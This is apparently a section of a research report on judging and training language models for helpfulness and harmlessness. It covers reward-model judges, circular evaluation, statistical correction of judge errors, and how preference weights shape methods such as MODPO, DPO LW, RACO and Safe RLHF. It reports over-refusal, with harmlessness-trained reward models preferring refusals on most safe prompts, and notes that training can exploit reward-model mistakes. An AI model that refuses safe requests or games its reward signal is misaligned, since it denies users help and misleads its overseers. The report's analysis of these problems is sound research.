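A reward or cost model can also act as the judge. It is inexpensive to run and gives the same answer the same score every time. It scores one answer at a time, so it has no order effects. However, it learns its criteria from its training pairs, and nobody can read those criteria directly.

Such a model can learn to prefer refusals in general. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparison data from 2022. A third learned from the helpfulness comparisons, a third from the harmlessness comparisons and a third from both. One test was XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous. The table shows how often the models scored the appropriate reply above the inappropriate one. Guessing would give 50%.

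| Training data | When refusing is right | When answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The harmlessness-only models looked almost perfect on dangerous requests, but they also preferred the refusal about 94% of the time on safe ones, so they had learned very little about telling the two apart. If one of them judged a harmlessness comparison, the model that refused more would nearly always win.

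Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data. Accuracy fell by 27.49 points when refusing was right and rose by 27.07 points when answering was right. These nearly equal and opposite changes suggest that the neurons mostly encode a general preference for refusing. The reward models were built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may learn finer distinctions. The unified cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation, built on a seven-billion-parameter model, correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

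### Circular evaluation

A scoring model is least trustworthy as a judge when it also supplied the training signal. Suppose a system writes 64 answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. The same model then compares that answer with a single new one from the same system. Each of the 65 answers is equally likely to have the top score, so the selected answer wins 64 times out of 65, or 98.5% of the time, even if the scores are random numbers. The MODPO paper leaves this kind of selection out of its main comparison on long-form question answering because the same reward models would have both selected and judged the answers.

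Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since it trains a model to produce whatever its reward model scores highly, including answers scored highly by mistake. Chittepu and colleagues evaluated HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF with the same reward and cost models used to train them both. Among pairs in which the cost model rated both answers safe, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF answer as more helpful in 92.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-3B and 70.21% for Llama 3.2 3B. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the win rates were only 64.0% and 62.5%. The prompts differed, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of reusing the training models as judges, but the independent judge's win rates are better evidence of helpfulness.

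The same dependence limits HC-RLHF's safety guarantee, which puts a statistical bound on the average cost that the trained cost model assigns to a model's answers. The bound doesn't cover any kind of harm that the cost model fails to detect. The threshold for harm is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons. They treated answers with a cost above zero as harmful, as in Safe RLHF, but didn't use the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

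An evaluation can also be circular if the scoring models and the model being tested learned from the same annotators. Dai and colleagues evaluated Safe RLHF with reward and cost models that they had not used in training, but those models learned from the same crowdworkers' preferences. Chen and colleagues plot RACO's scores from two scoring models released with BeaverTails, and RACO trains on pairs from the same family of datasets. If those annotators liked a certain style of refusal, a model could learn that style in training and then score well for it. GPT-5.1 did not learn its preferences mainly from those annotators, so the win rates are a useful check on the scores.

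Some experiments are deliberately circular. In one comparison, the MODPO paper used the same two scoring models to relabel the training pairs and then to judge the results. Because the scoring models define what is correct, this is a fair test of which method better optimises a known goal, but it provides no evidence that people would find the resulting answers safer.

### Correcting for known judge errors

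If people label a small sample of the answers, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its results. The method of Feng and colleagues applies to pass-or-fail verdicts on single answers, such as harmful or harmless. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, the judge flags a share

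$$R_J = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \theta = \frac{R_J - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For example, suppose people label 200 answers and find 20 harmful and 180 harmless. The judge flags 16 of the 20, for a TPR of 80%, and 18 of the 180, for an FPR of 10%. It then flags 17% of 10,000 further answers. The corrected harmful rate is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. Without the correction, the model would look 1.7 times as harmful as it is, because most flags are false alarms.

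The correction is itself uncertain, since it relies on error rates from a small sample. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the human sample and n_J is the number that only the judge labels, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{R_J(1-R_J)}{n_J} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

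In the example, this standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone also give an estimate of 10%, but with a standard error of 2.1 points, so ignoring the judge would have been better. More judge labels would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human ones. A better judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, would lower the standard error to about 1.4 points. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is good enough to be worth using this way. Their experiments on Safe RLHF data fit it, since the method clearly beat human labels alone when the judge was reliable.

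Their main goal is to certify that a model's harmful rate is below some limit α. They convert the limit into the flag rate that the judge would produce at that limit, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α, and then subtract a margin for uncertainty. To keep the risk of wrongly passing a model at about 5%, the judge's flag rate must be below

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

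With the original judge and a limit of 20%, α′ is 24% and c is 19.8%. The model passes because the observed 17% is below c. With a limit of 15%, c falls to 16.6% and the model fails, even though its estimated harmful rate is only 10%.

The correction above uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, although they are also direct evidence of the harmful rate. Prediction-powered inference combines the human and judge labels more directly. It starts with the judge's 17% and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the small sample. People labeled 10% of the sample harmful and the judge labeled 17%, so the difference is −7 points and the estimate is again 10%. A refined version gives the judge's labels only partial weight, so even a mediocre judge improves on the human labels alone. In this example, its standard error would be about 1.8 points.

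*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the harmful rate, TPR and FPR together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most likely. It restricts TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given the human sample. In the example, the judge's TPR would have to lie between about 67% and 87%. The restriction makes the estimate more stable, but introduces some bias if the true value is outside the range. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative when the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. These are squared errors, so the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

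These methods correct the share of answers that fail a test, but the same algebra works for win rates, which come from comparisons, if there are no ties. θ becomes the share of prompts on which the evaluated model's answer is better, TPR the chance that the judge picks that answer when it is better, and FPR the chance that the judge picks it when it is worse. Suppose the measured win rate is 60%. If the judge is right 79% of the time whichever model is better, TPR is 79%, FPR is 21%, and the corrected win rate is 67%. But suppose the evaluated model apologises more than its opponent and the judge favours apologies, picking that model's answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. The corrected win rate is then 40%, which means the evaluated model is the less harmless of the two.

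Researchers therefore need human labels for the two models they are comparing, because a judge's error rates on other models may be quite different. They also need to choose the annotators' instructions carefully, since the correction treats the human labels as the truth. If the annotators punish evasiveness, as Anthropic's did, evasive answers will also lower a model's corrected win rate.

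## How does the preference weight change the model being judged?

A preference weight sets how much each objective counts in training, but it does not by itself determine how helpful or harmless the trained model is. Even with unlimited training, two methods that use the same starting model, data and weight can produce different trade-offs. This happens partly because some methods apply the weight to reward scores and others to training losses.

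### The weighted objective and its optimum

For a prompt x and an answer y, let r_help(x, y) be a reward for helpfulness and r_harm(x, y) a reward for harmlessness, which is higher for safer answers. The weighted reward is

$$R_w(x,y) = w_{\text{help}}\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-w_{\text{help}})\, r_{\text{harm}}(x,y).$$

A model trained on this reward alone would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer scored highly by mistake. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. In this report's notation, Zhou and colleagues write the objective as

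$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_w(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_SFT(y|x) is the SFT model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The average is over the prompts and the answers that the model in training generates.

For a single prompt, the same objective can be rewritten as

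$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{R_w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π*. The optimal model's probability for each answer is therefore the SFT model's probability multiplied by exp(weighted reward / β), then rescaled using Z(x).

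For two answers, A and B, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A|x)}{\pi^*(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(B|x)} \times e^{(R_w(x,A)-R_w(x,B))/\beta}.$$

The weight determines which answer has the higher weighted reward, and β determines how much a difference in reward changes the model's odds of choosing one answer over another. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. If answer A leads answer B by 0.2, A's odds against B rise by a factor of 1.5 when β is 0.5 and by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.1. Zhou and colleagues tested both values of β.

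The SFT model's odds stay in the formula at every weight, so the result also depends on the starting model. Chen and colleagues trained some RACO models from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma, which their developers had already trained for safety. They trained others from base versions, after supervised fine-tuning on BeaverTails answers. The same weight of 0.5 is therefore applied to quite different starting models.

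### Weighting the rewards

The most direct way to use the weight is to train a scoring model for each objective, then run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the scores.

MODPO aims at the same optimum without reinforcement learning. It first trains a harmlessness reward, then trains the language model on the helpfulness pairs with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_{\text{help}}}\,\Delta - \frac{1-w_{\text{help}}}{w_{\text{help}}}\big(r_{\text{harm}}(x,y^{+})-r_{\text{harm}}(x,y^{-})\big)\right)\right].$$

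In this formula y⁺ is the more helpful answer, and Δ is how much training has raised its log-probability relative to that of y⁻. The second term, which Zhou and colleagues call the margin, accounts for harmlessness. Suppose w_help is 0.5 and the more helpful answer scores 4 points lower on harmlessness. Before training Δ is zero, so the number inside σ is 4 and the loss is only 0.018, which gives the model almost no push towards the helpful answer. If that answer instead scored 4 points higher on harmlessness, the loss would start at 4.018 and the push would be strong. The margin has a size of 4 in both cases, but its size would be 16 if w_help were 0.2 and 1 if w_help were 0.8.

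Training on a helpfulness pair never pushes the model directly towards the less helpful answer, however dangerous the more helpful one is. The push towards safety comes from pairs where annotators happened to find the safer answer more helpful, and these get a very large loss. So MODPO relies on some disagreement in the labels, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

The formula divides by zero when w_help is zero, so Zhou and colleagues used the first-stage model for that case. That model was trained only on harmlessness pairs and also supplied the harmlessness reward.

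### Weighting the losses

DPO LW applies the weight to the two DPO losses instead. To see what this does, take one pair of answers and let h be β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of A against B. If annotators label A both more helpful and more harmless, the two losses are identical and their weights add up to 1. The combined loss is then −log σ(h) at every weight. If A is more helpful and B more harmless, the combined loss is

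$$-w_{\text{help}}\log\sigma(h) - (1-w_{\text{help}})\log\sigma(-h),$$

which is lowest when σ(h) = w_help.

The weight therefore acts only through the pairs on which the labels conflict. At a weight of 0.5, the loss on such a pair is lowest when h is zero, so the model keeps the SFT model's odds between the two answers. If the SFT model usually gave the dangerous answer, training on these pairs alone would not change that. A real model also learns from the other pairs, so its behaviour could still change.

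The share of conflicting pairs therefore affects how much the weight can change the model. In a separate experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, Chen and colleagues trained models for quality and conciseness. Annotators had preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so the two objectives conflicted in those pairs. On the other 40%, changing the weight would not change the DPO LW loss. A safety dataset could have a very different share of conflicting pairs.

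### Correcting the training step

RACO starts from the same weighted losses but changes how the model moves at each step. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Call the two gradients g_help and g_harm. DPO LW moves against their weighted sum,

$$g_0 = w_{\text{help}}\, g_{\text{help}} + (1-w_{\text{help}})\, g_{\text{harm}}.$$

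When the gradients conflict, this step can lower one loss and raise the other, even if some other direction would lower both. RACO looks for a better direction with conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an earlier technique for training one model on several tasks. At each step it chooses a second mixture of the gradients, with shares p_help and p_harm that add up to 1, to protect the objective that would otherwise improve least:

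$$\min_{p}\; G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|, \qquad G_p = p_{\text{help}}\, g_{\text{help}} + p_{\text{harm}}\, g_{\text{harm}}.$$

It then adds a correction to g₀ in the direction of this mixture. The correction is c times as long as g₀, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The objective that most needs protection is often the one the user cares about least. Chen and colleagues therefore clip each objective's share so that it can't exceed the user's weight for that objective. If w_help is 0.2 and the calculation gives helpfulness a share of 0.7, RACO cuts the share to 0.2 before forming the correction.

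The effect can be seen in a tiny model with two parameters and two completely opposed objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows the losses at the start and after 100 steps.

| Method | Loss on the 0.05 objective | Loss on the 0.95 objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, as in DPO LW | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad without clipping | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
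| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With identical weights, the three methods have reached three different trade-offs. With enough steps, each would reach the single minimum of the weighted loss in this example, where the two losses are about 3.00 and 0.05. RACO's weighted loss was lower than the plain method's after one step (0.39 against 0.42) and slightly higher after 100 steps.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can settle only where the weighted sum of the gradients is zero, which is also the condition for DPO LW to settle. The proof assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches. A large model also has many such points, so the two methods may well settle at different ones. Some of the difference between a RACO model and a DPO LW model at the same weight probably comes from the path each method took during training and from when training stopped.

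On the Reddit summaries, with the quality weight at 0.8 or 0.2, DPO LW generally improved the favoured objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. Clipping mattered most at those two weights and little at 0.5.

The constant c also affects the trade-off. When Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.35 to 0.45 on the summaries, quality rose modestly and the summaries got longer, even with the same weights. After trying several values, they settled on 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for both raw models. The same weight may therefore have a somewhat different effect in each column of their win-rate table.

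### A rival that sets its own weights

The other rival in the RACO experiments was AMoPO, which originally chose its own weights. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, rewrite each prompt once per objective, naming the objective and the answer's score on it. They then take the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the two answers and calculate their mean and variance. A random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance becomes the objective's raw weight. Finally, they turn the raw weights a₁, a₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1:

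$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The weights are meant to emphasise the objectives on which the model is more confident, but with two objectives they will usually stay close to equal. Draws of 0.6 and 0.4 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 need draws that differ by 1.39, and two average probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Liu and colleagues found that sampling the weights, instead of fixing them at equal values, raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 only from 63.6% to 63.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but from 65.3% to 69.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

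Liu and colleagues point out that other ways of choosing weights can replace the random draw. Chen and colleagues list AMoPO among the methods that accept a user's weights, but don't explain how they gave it w_help. AMoPO's loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. It doesn't include an SFT model, so it has no explicit penalty for drifting from that model. Its designers tested it on helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, but not on harmlessness. A RACO win over AMoPO "at a weight of 0.2" is therefore hard to interpret as a comparison of two models with the same priorities.

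### Why 0.5 is not a balance

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Of the annotators, 70% find A more helpful and 99% find B more harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A leads by 0.85 points of helpfulness reward and B leads by 4.60 points of harmlessness reward. With equal weights, B is ahead by 1.87 points. Methods that weight the rewards, such as MODPO, move the model towards A only if the helpfulness weight, w_help, is above 0.84.

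DPO LW averages the percentages instead of the rewards. Its loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(h) = w_{\text{help}}\times 0.70 + (1-w_{\text{help}})\times 0.01,$$

and this favours A whenever w_help is above 0.71. At a weight of 0.8, MODPO would therefore make A less likely than it was in the SFT model, and DPO LW would make it more likely. At a weight of 0.5 both methods favour B, but not equally. If β is 0.5, MODPO cuts A's odds against B to 2.4% of their original value, while DPO LW cuts them to 30%.

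This might help to explain why MODPO consistently beat DPO LW in experiments where two scoring models supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the experiments, suggest that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once may have worsened DPO LW's results. But DPO LW was also trained towards a different target, and the evaluation measured the rewards that MODPO is designed to maximise.

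Label noise also changes the effect of a given weight. If only 90% of annotators had found B more harmless, its lead would have been 2.20 points instead of 4.60, and the break-even weight for MODPO would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.72. When annotators disagree more on an objective, its reward differences are smaller, so it has less influence at the same weight.

Other training choices can change the scale of the rewards even if the weight stays the same. In Safe RLHF, for example, Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on safety labels as well as comparisons, and in the second and third rounds they penalised large scores in both scoring models. Changing β doesn't change the break-even weight, but it does change how far the model moves in either direction. Stopping training early leaves the model between its starting point and the optimum.

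A weighted sum also lets gains on one objective offset losses on the other. At a w_help of 0.8, an answer that gains 5 points of helpfulness and loses 10 points of harmlessness comes out 2 points ahead. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises weighted sums for this reason and recommends hard limits or a strict order of priority in which safety comes first. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that human preferences add up in this way.

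### Seven fixed penalties and an adjustable one

The fixed penalties in the Safe RLHF experiment are an early test of how the weight affects behaviour. Dai and colleagues trained each model on the reward minus ν times the cost, where ν is the penalty. Dividing by 1 + ν turns this into the weighted reward, with

$$w_{\text{help}} = \frac{1}{1+\nu}.$$

GPT-4 compared every model with the SFT model, on helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

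| Penalty ν | Equivalent w_help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.67 | One objective over-optimised at the other's expense |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.33 | Better on both together, but behind the adjustable penalty |
| 5, 10 and 100 | 0.17, 0.09 and 0.01 | One objective over-optimised at the other's expense |

The useful range of w_help was narrow and off-centre. A weight of 0.33 was still acceptable, but 0.67 was too high. The range could easily have been different with another cost model.

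The penalties at the high end may look worse than the weight alone would make them, because multiplying the cost by 100 also makes the total reward much larger. Unless training corrects for this, setting ν to 100 is equivalent to setting w_help to 0.01 and dividing β by 101, which lets the model drift much further from the SFT model.

The adjustable version avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues divide the combined training signal by 1 + λ, where λ is the current penalty, and split the drift penalty between the reward and the cost so that its strength stays the same. They update λ with the rule

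$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where J_C is the amount by which the recent average cost exceeds the limit and α sets the speed. In the first round λ started at 1, which is a w_help of 0.5, and α was 0.01. If the average cost were 5 points over the limit, one update would raise λ to 1.05 and lower w_help to 0.49.

The developer chooses a limit on harm, and training finds the weight that meets it. The limit was an average cost of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Dai and colleagues originally wanted no answer to have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead. Under an average limit, several very safe answers can make up for a dangerous one.

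### Six weights and a front

For the test with human labels, Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on a sample of 10,000 BeaverTails examples at each of their six weights. They presented the results as a front, plotting each model's harmlessness win rate against its helpfulness win rate. Each model was compared with the SFT model, so the plot shows how the models differ from one another as well as from the baseline. MODPO produced a better front than reinforcement learning did with the same weights.

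When scoring models supplied the labels, MODPO did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning was slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because refusing is a trivial way to be harmless, which reinforcement learning finds easily. They also treated drift from the SFT model as a third quantity to keep low, since a small gain in reward may not be worth a much larger change in the model. At a β of 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead over reinforcement learning but also drifted slightly more.

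The plots probably make both methods look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues tested each model after every tenth of a pass through the data and left out the results that were not on any front. Picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. Leaving out the rest also hides how often a given weight produced a poor model, which matters to a developer who can do only one training run.

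### What a weighted sum can miss

A sweep of weights can miss some of the models on the Pareto front. Suppose that three models are available, with these average scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 20 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious | 20 | 90 |

All three are on the front because none beats another on both objectives. With equal weights, Bold and Cautious each score 55 and Middle scores 50. Bold has the highest weighted score at weights above 0.5 and Cautious has the highest below 0.5, so Middle doesn't win at any weight. A sweep would show a jump between Cautious and Bold at 0.5. If Middle scored 60 on both objectives, it would win at weights between 0.43 and 0.57.

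On a chart with one objective on each axis, models with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line. Changing the weight tilts the line, and the best model is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. A model in a dent in the Pareto front is never the best at any weight, because the line always touches another model after it.

Other rules can select Middle. One is to measure each model's shortfall from the best score on each objective, multiply by the weights, and choose the model whose larger shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, Middle's larger shortfall is 20, compared with 35 for each of the others. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this rule, the weighted Tchebycheff method, to improve the software that surrounds AI agents. On one of its benchmarks, a single version ended up best on both objectives, so no trade-off remained.

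How much this matters for language models is less clear than many papers suggest. A developer could answer each prompt with Bold or Cautious at random and average 55 on both objectives, which beats Middle. The ideal optimum at the start of this section allows any mixture of answers, so its front of average rewards has no dents. Gaps must come from the limits of real networks and training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly point to the complicated relation between a model's parameters and its scores. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the front irregularly in a language-model alignment task, and gives the same explanation.

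However, a model that fully answers a random half of all dangerous requests would be a poor substitute for one that gives careful partial answers to all of them, even if its average scores were higher.

Replacing the weighted sum is not easy either. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rules that give more weight to whichever objective is doing worst. These rules can reach the dents in theory, but the paper also documents how they fail in practice.

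### Weights that move

Changing a fixed weight can also have little effect on the result. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. Using GRPO, a common training algorithm, they tried accuracy weights of 0.5, 0.334 and 0.25. Average accuracy was 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7% respectively, so halving the weight did not reduce accuracy. The answers got slightly shorter, from 701 tokens to 650. One possible reason is that some objectives are easier to learn. Lu and colleagues found that the easy ones stop improving early but continue to take up their full share of the training signal.

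One proposed remedy, for users who have stated weights, keeps those weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the ratio between the objectives unchanged. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the Pareto front. With the accuracy weight at 0.5 and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, and the answers became slightly shorter and clearer. With nearly equal weights, accuracy and clarity fell. A second method, for users who have not stated any weights, shifts weight during training towards the objectives from which the model can learn most.

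*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) goes further and drops the user's weights, on the grounds that people often choose them subjectively. Its method, PAMA, looks for a point from which no small change would improve every objective. But many points meet that condition, and some are bad. Lu and colleagues' version of PAMA reached only 36% accuracy on the mathematics problems, though they had to write the code themselves and it may not have matched the original.

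Other researchers let users choose the trade-off after training. Some train a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. Others train one model per objective and average the models' parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested this method under the name "DPO soups". With two models, a weight of 0.5 puts the parameters halfway between theirs, but the resulting behaviour may not be halfway between theirs.

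Evenly spaced weights don't guarantee evenly spaced models in any of these methods. *SURF* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the weights until the solutions spread evenly along the front. A simpler precaution is to measure the helpfulness and harmlessness of every model in a sweep, then compare methods at equal helpfulness instead of equal weight. For example, if one method's model at a weight of 0.5 is as helpful as another's at 0.8, those are the two models to compare on harmlessness.

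## Why does the win rate rise or fall as the weight changes?

A harmlessness win rate compares two models, so it can change with the preference weight because the evaluated model changes, the baseline changes, or both do. With a fixed baseline, only the evaluated model changes, so if its win rate falls as w_help rises, the judge rates it as less harmless at higher weights. With a matched-weight baseline, both models change and the win rate shows only the gap between the two methods, so it could stay at 50% even if both models became far more dangerous.

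### Fixed and matched opponents

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare each of its trained models with the same baseline, an SFT version of Alpaca-7B. Its method, SACPO, trains a model for helpfulness first and then for safety, with an adjustable strength for the safety stage. One setting counts safety ten times as much as helpfulness, which is equivalent to a w_help of 0.09. The safety stage raised the harmlessness win rate substantially and lowered the helpfulness win rate slightly, and changing its strength shifted the balance between the two. Because the baseline was fixed, these shifts must come from the trained model, apart from noise.

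A fixed opponent also makes it easier to compare results across objectives. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine models trained for different preferences, reports win rates against one reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three objectives. It then compares methods by their lowest win rate across the three, where higher is better. This comparison would make little sense if the opponent changed between objectives.

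Chen and colleagues use matched-weight baselines, which suit a developer who has already chosen a weight and needs to choose a method. But the developer can't use them to determine how safe the resulting model will be or what would happen at another weight.

### A toy case with two answers

Suppose that every prompt is dangerous and that a model can only refuse or comply. The judge prefers a refusal, and calls it a tie if both models do the same thing. If the evaluated model refuses with probability a and its opponent with probability b, then counting ties as half a win gives

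$$\text{win rate} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

The win rate is therefore 50% plus half the difference in refusal rates. Suppose one method produces model A, which refuses with probability σ(4 − 6w), and another produces model B, which refuses with probability σ(6 − 8w), where w is w_help. Suppose also that the SFT model refuses half the time.

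| w_help | A refuses | B refuses | A against SFT | B against SFT | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 99% | 72% | 74% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 69% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 40% | 41% | 45% | 45% |

Against the SFT model, A's win rate falls from 72% to 41%. Because 41% is below 50%, training at a weight of 0.8 has made A less harmless than the model it started from. The comparison with B doesn't show this. Between weights of 0.5 and 0.8, A's refusal rate drops by 42 points, but its win rate against B rises slightly because B's refusal rate drops even more, by 48 points.

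At a weight of 0, both models refuse at least 98% of the time, and A's win rate against B is 49%. At a weight of 1, both refuse only 12% of the time, and A's win rate is 50%. A matched win rate near 50% can therefore occur when both models are very safe or when both are very dangerous.

The rule for ties can change the shape of the curve. If ties don't count, A's win rate against B is 17% at a weight of 0.2, 27% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.8, so it rises at every step instead of dipping in the middle. At a weight of 0.2 the two models behave alike on 93% of prompts, so counting ties as half a win pulls the win rate close to 50%. Dropping ties leaves only the few prompts where one model refused and the other complied. *MPO* drops ties, whereas Chen and colleagues probably count them as half a win.

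With a fixed baseline, the starting model limits how high the win rate can go. In the toy case, a model that always refused would score 75% against the SFT model. If the SFT model already refused 95% of the time, the same always-refusing model would score only 52.5%. Instruction-tuned models have usually had safety training already, so their fixed-baseline curves might look almost flat at low helpfulness weights. A matched comparison has the same problem if both methods produce models that nearly always refuse.

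### RACO against two rivals

The table gives all 24 win rates that Chen and colleagues report for RACO on the safety task. Names with "Instruct" refer to instruction-tuned models, and names with "Base" refer to raw ones.

| Starting model | Rival | w_help = 0.2 | w_help = 0.5 | w_help = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | DPO LW | 63.86% | 50.60% | 53.01% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AMoPO | 78.92% | 59.03% | 66.27% |
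| Qwen3-4B-Base | DPO LW | 57.83% | 64.46% | 53.61% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMoPO | 43.37% | 49.39% | 54.21% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | DPO LW | 47.59% | 48.80% | 54.82% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | AMoPO | 45.78% | 47.00% | 63.86% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | DPO LW | 57.83% | 59.04% | 70.48% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | AMoPO | 66.27% | 71.08% | 76.51% |

The effect of the weight depends on the starting model. For Gemma3-4B-Base, RACO's win rate rises with w_help against both rivals. For Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it also trends upward but starts lower. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RACO does best at a weight of 0.2 and worst at 0.5. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate rises steadily against AMoPO but peaks at 0.5 against DPO LW. The average win rate over all eight comparisons is 57.7% at 0.2, 56.2% at 0.5 and 61.6% at 0.8, with no steady trend.

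RACO's win rate falls below 50% in six cells, four for Gemma3-4B-Instruct and two for Qwen3-4B-Base against AMoPO. None of the six is at a weight of 0.8. Some of these losses are narrow. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* confirms that the Safe RLHF test has 83 red-teaming prompts, and every percentage in the table fits a whole or half number of wins out of 83. On that count, 49.39% is 41 wins, half a win short of an even score. The lowest figure for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 50.60%, is 42 wins, half a win above an even score.

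For a given starting model and weight, both rivals are compared with the same RACO model, so when RACO's win rate is 57.83% against DPO LW and 43.37% against AMoPO, the difference must come from the rivals or from noise. When the weight changes, all three models change, but the win rates against the two rivals still move in the same direction in seven of the eight steps. This could happen because both win rates depend on the same RACO model, or because the two rivals respond to the weight in similar ways. Either way, rises against both rivals aren't two independent pieces of evidence about RACO.

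### Do the rivals trade away helpfulness?

Chen and colleagues argue that RACO's results are weaker at low helpfulness weights on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct because the competing methods become slightly more harmless than RACO by giving up a lot of helpfulness. The judge puts harmlessness first, so it gives RACO little credit for the helpfulness it kept. At higher helpfulness weights, the competing methods lose this advantage and RACO's win rate recovers.

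The explanation fits Gemma3-4B-Instruct well. RACO loses narrowly to both rivals at a weight of 0.2 and beats both at 0.8. Chen and colleagues also conclude from their plots of average helpfulness and harmlessness scores that RACO is the only method that consistently balances the two objectives on this model and on Qwen3-4B-Base.

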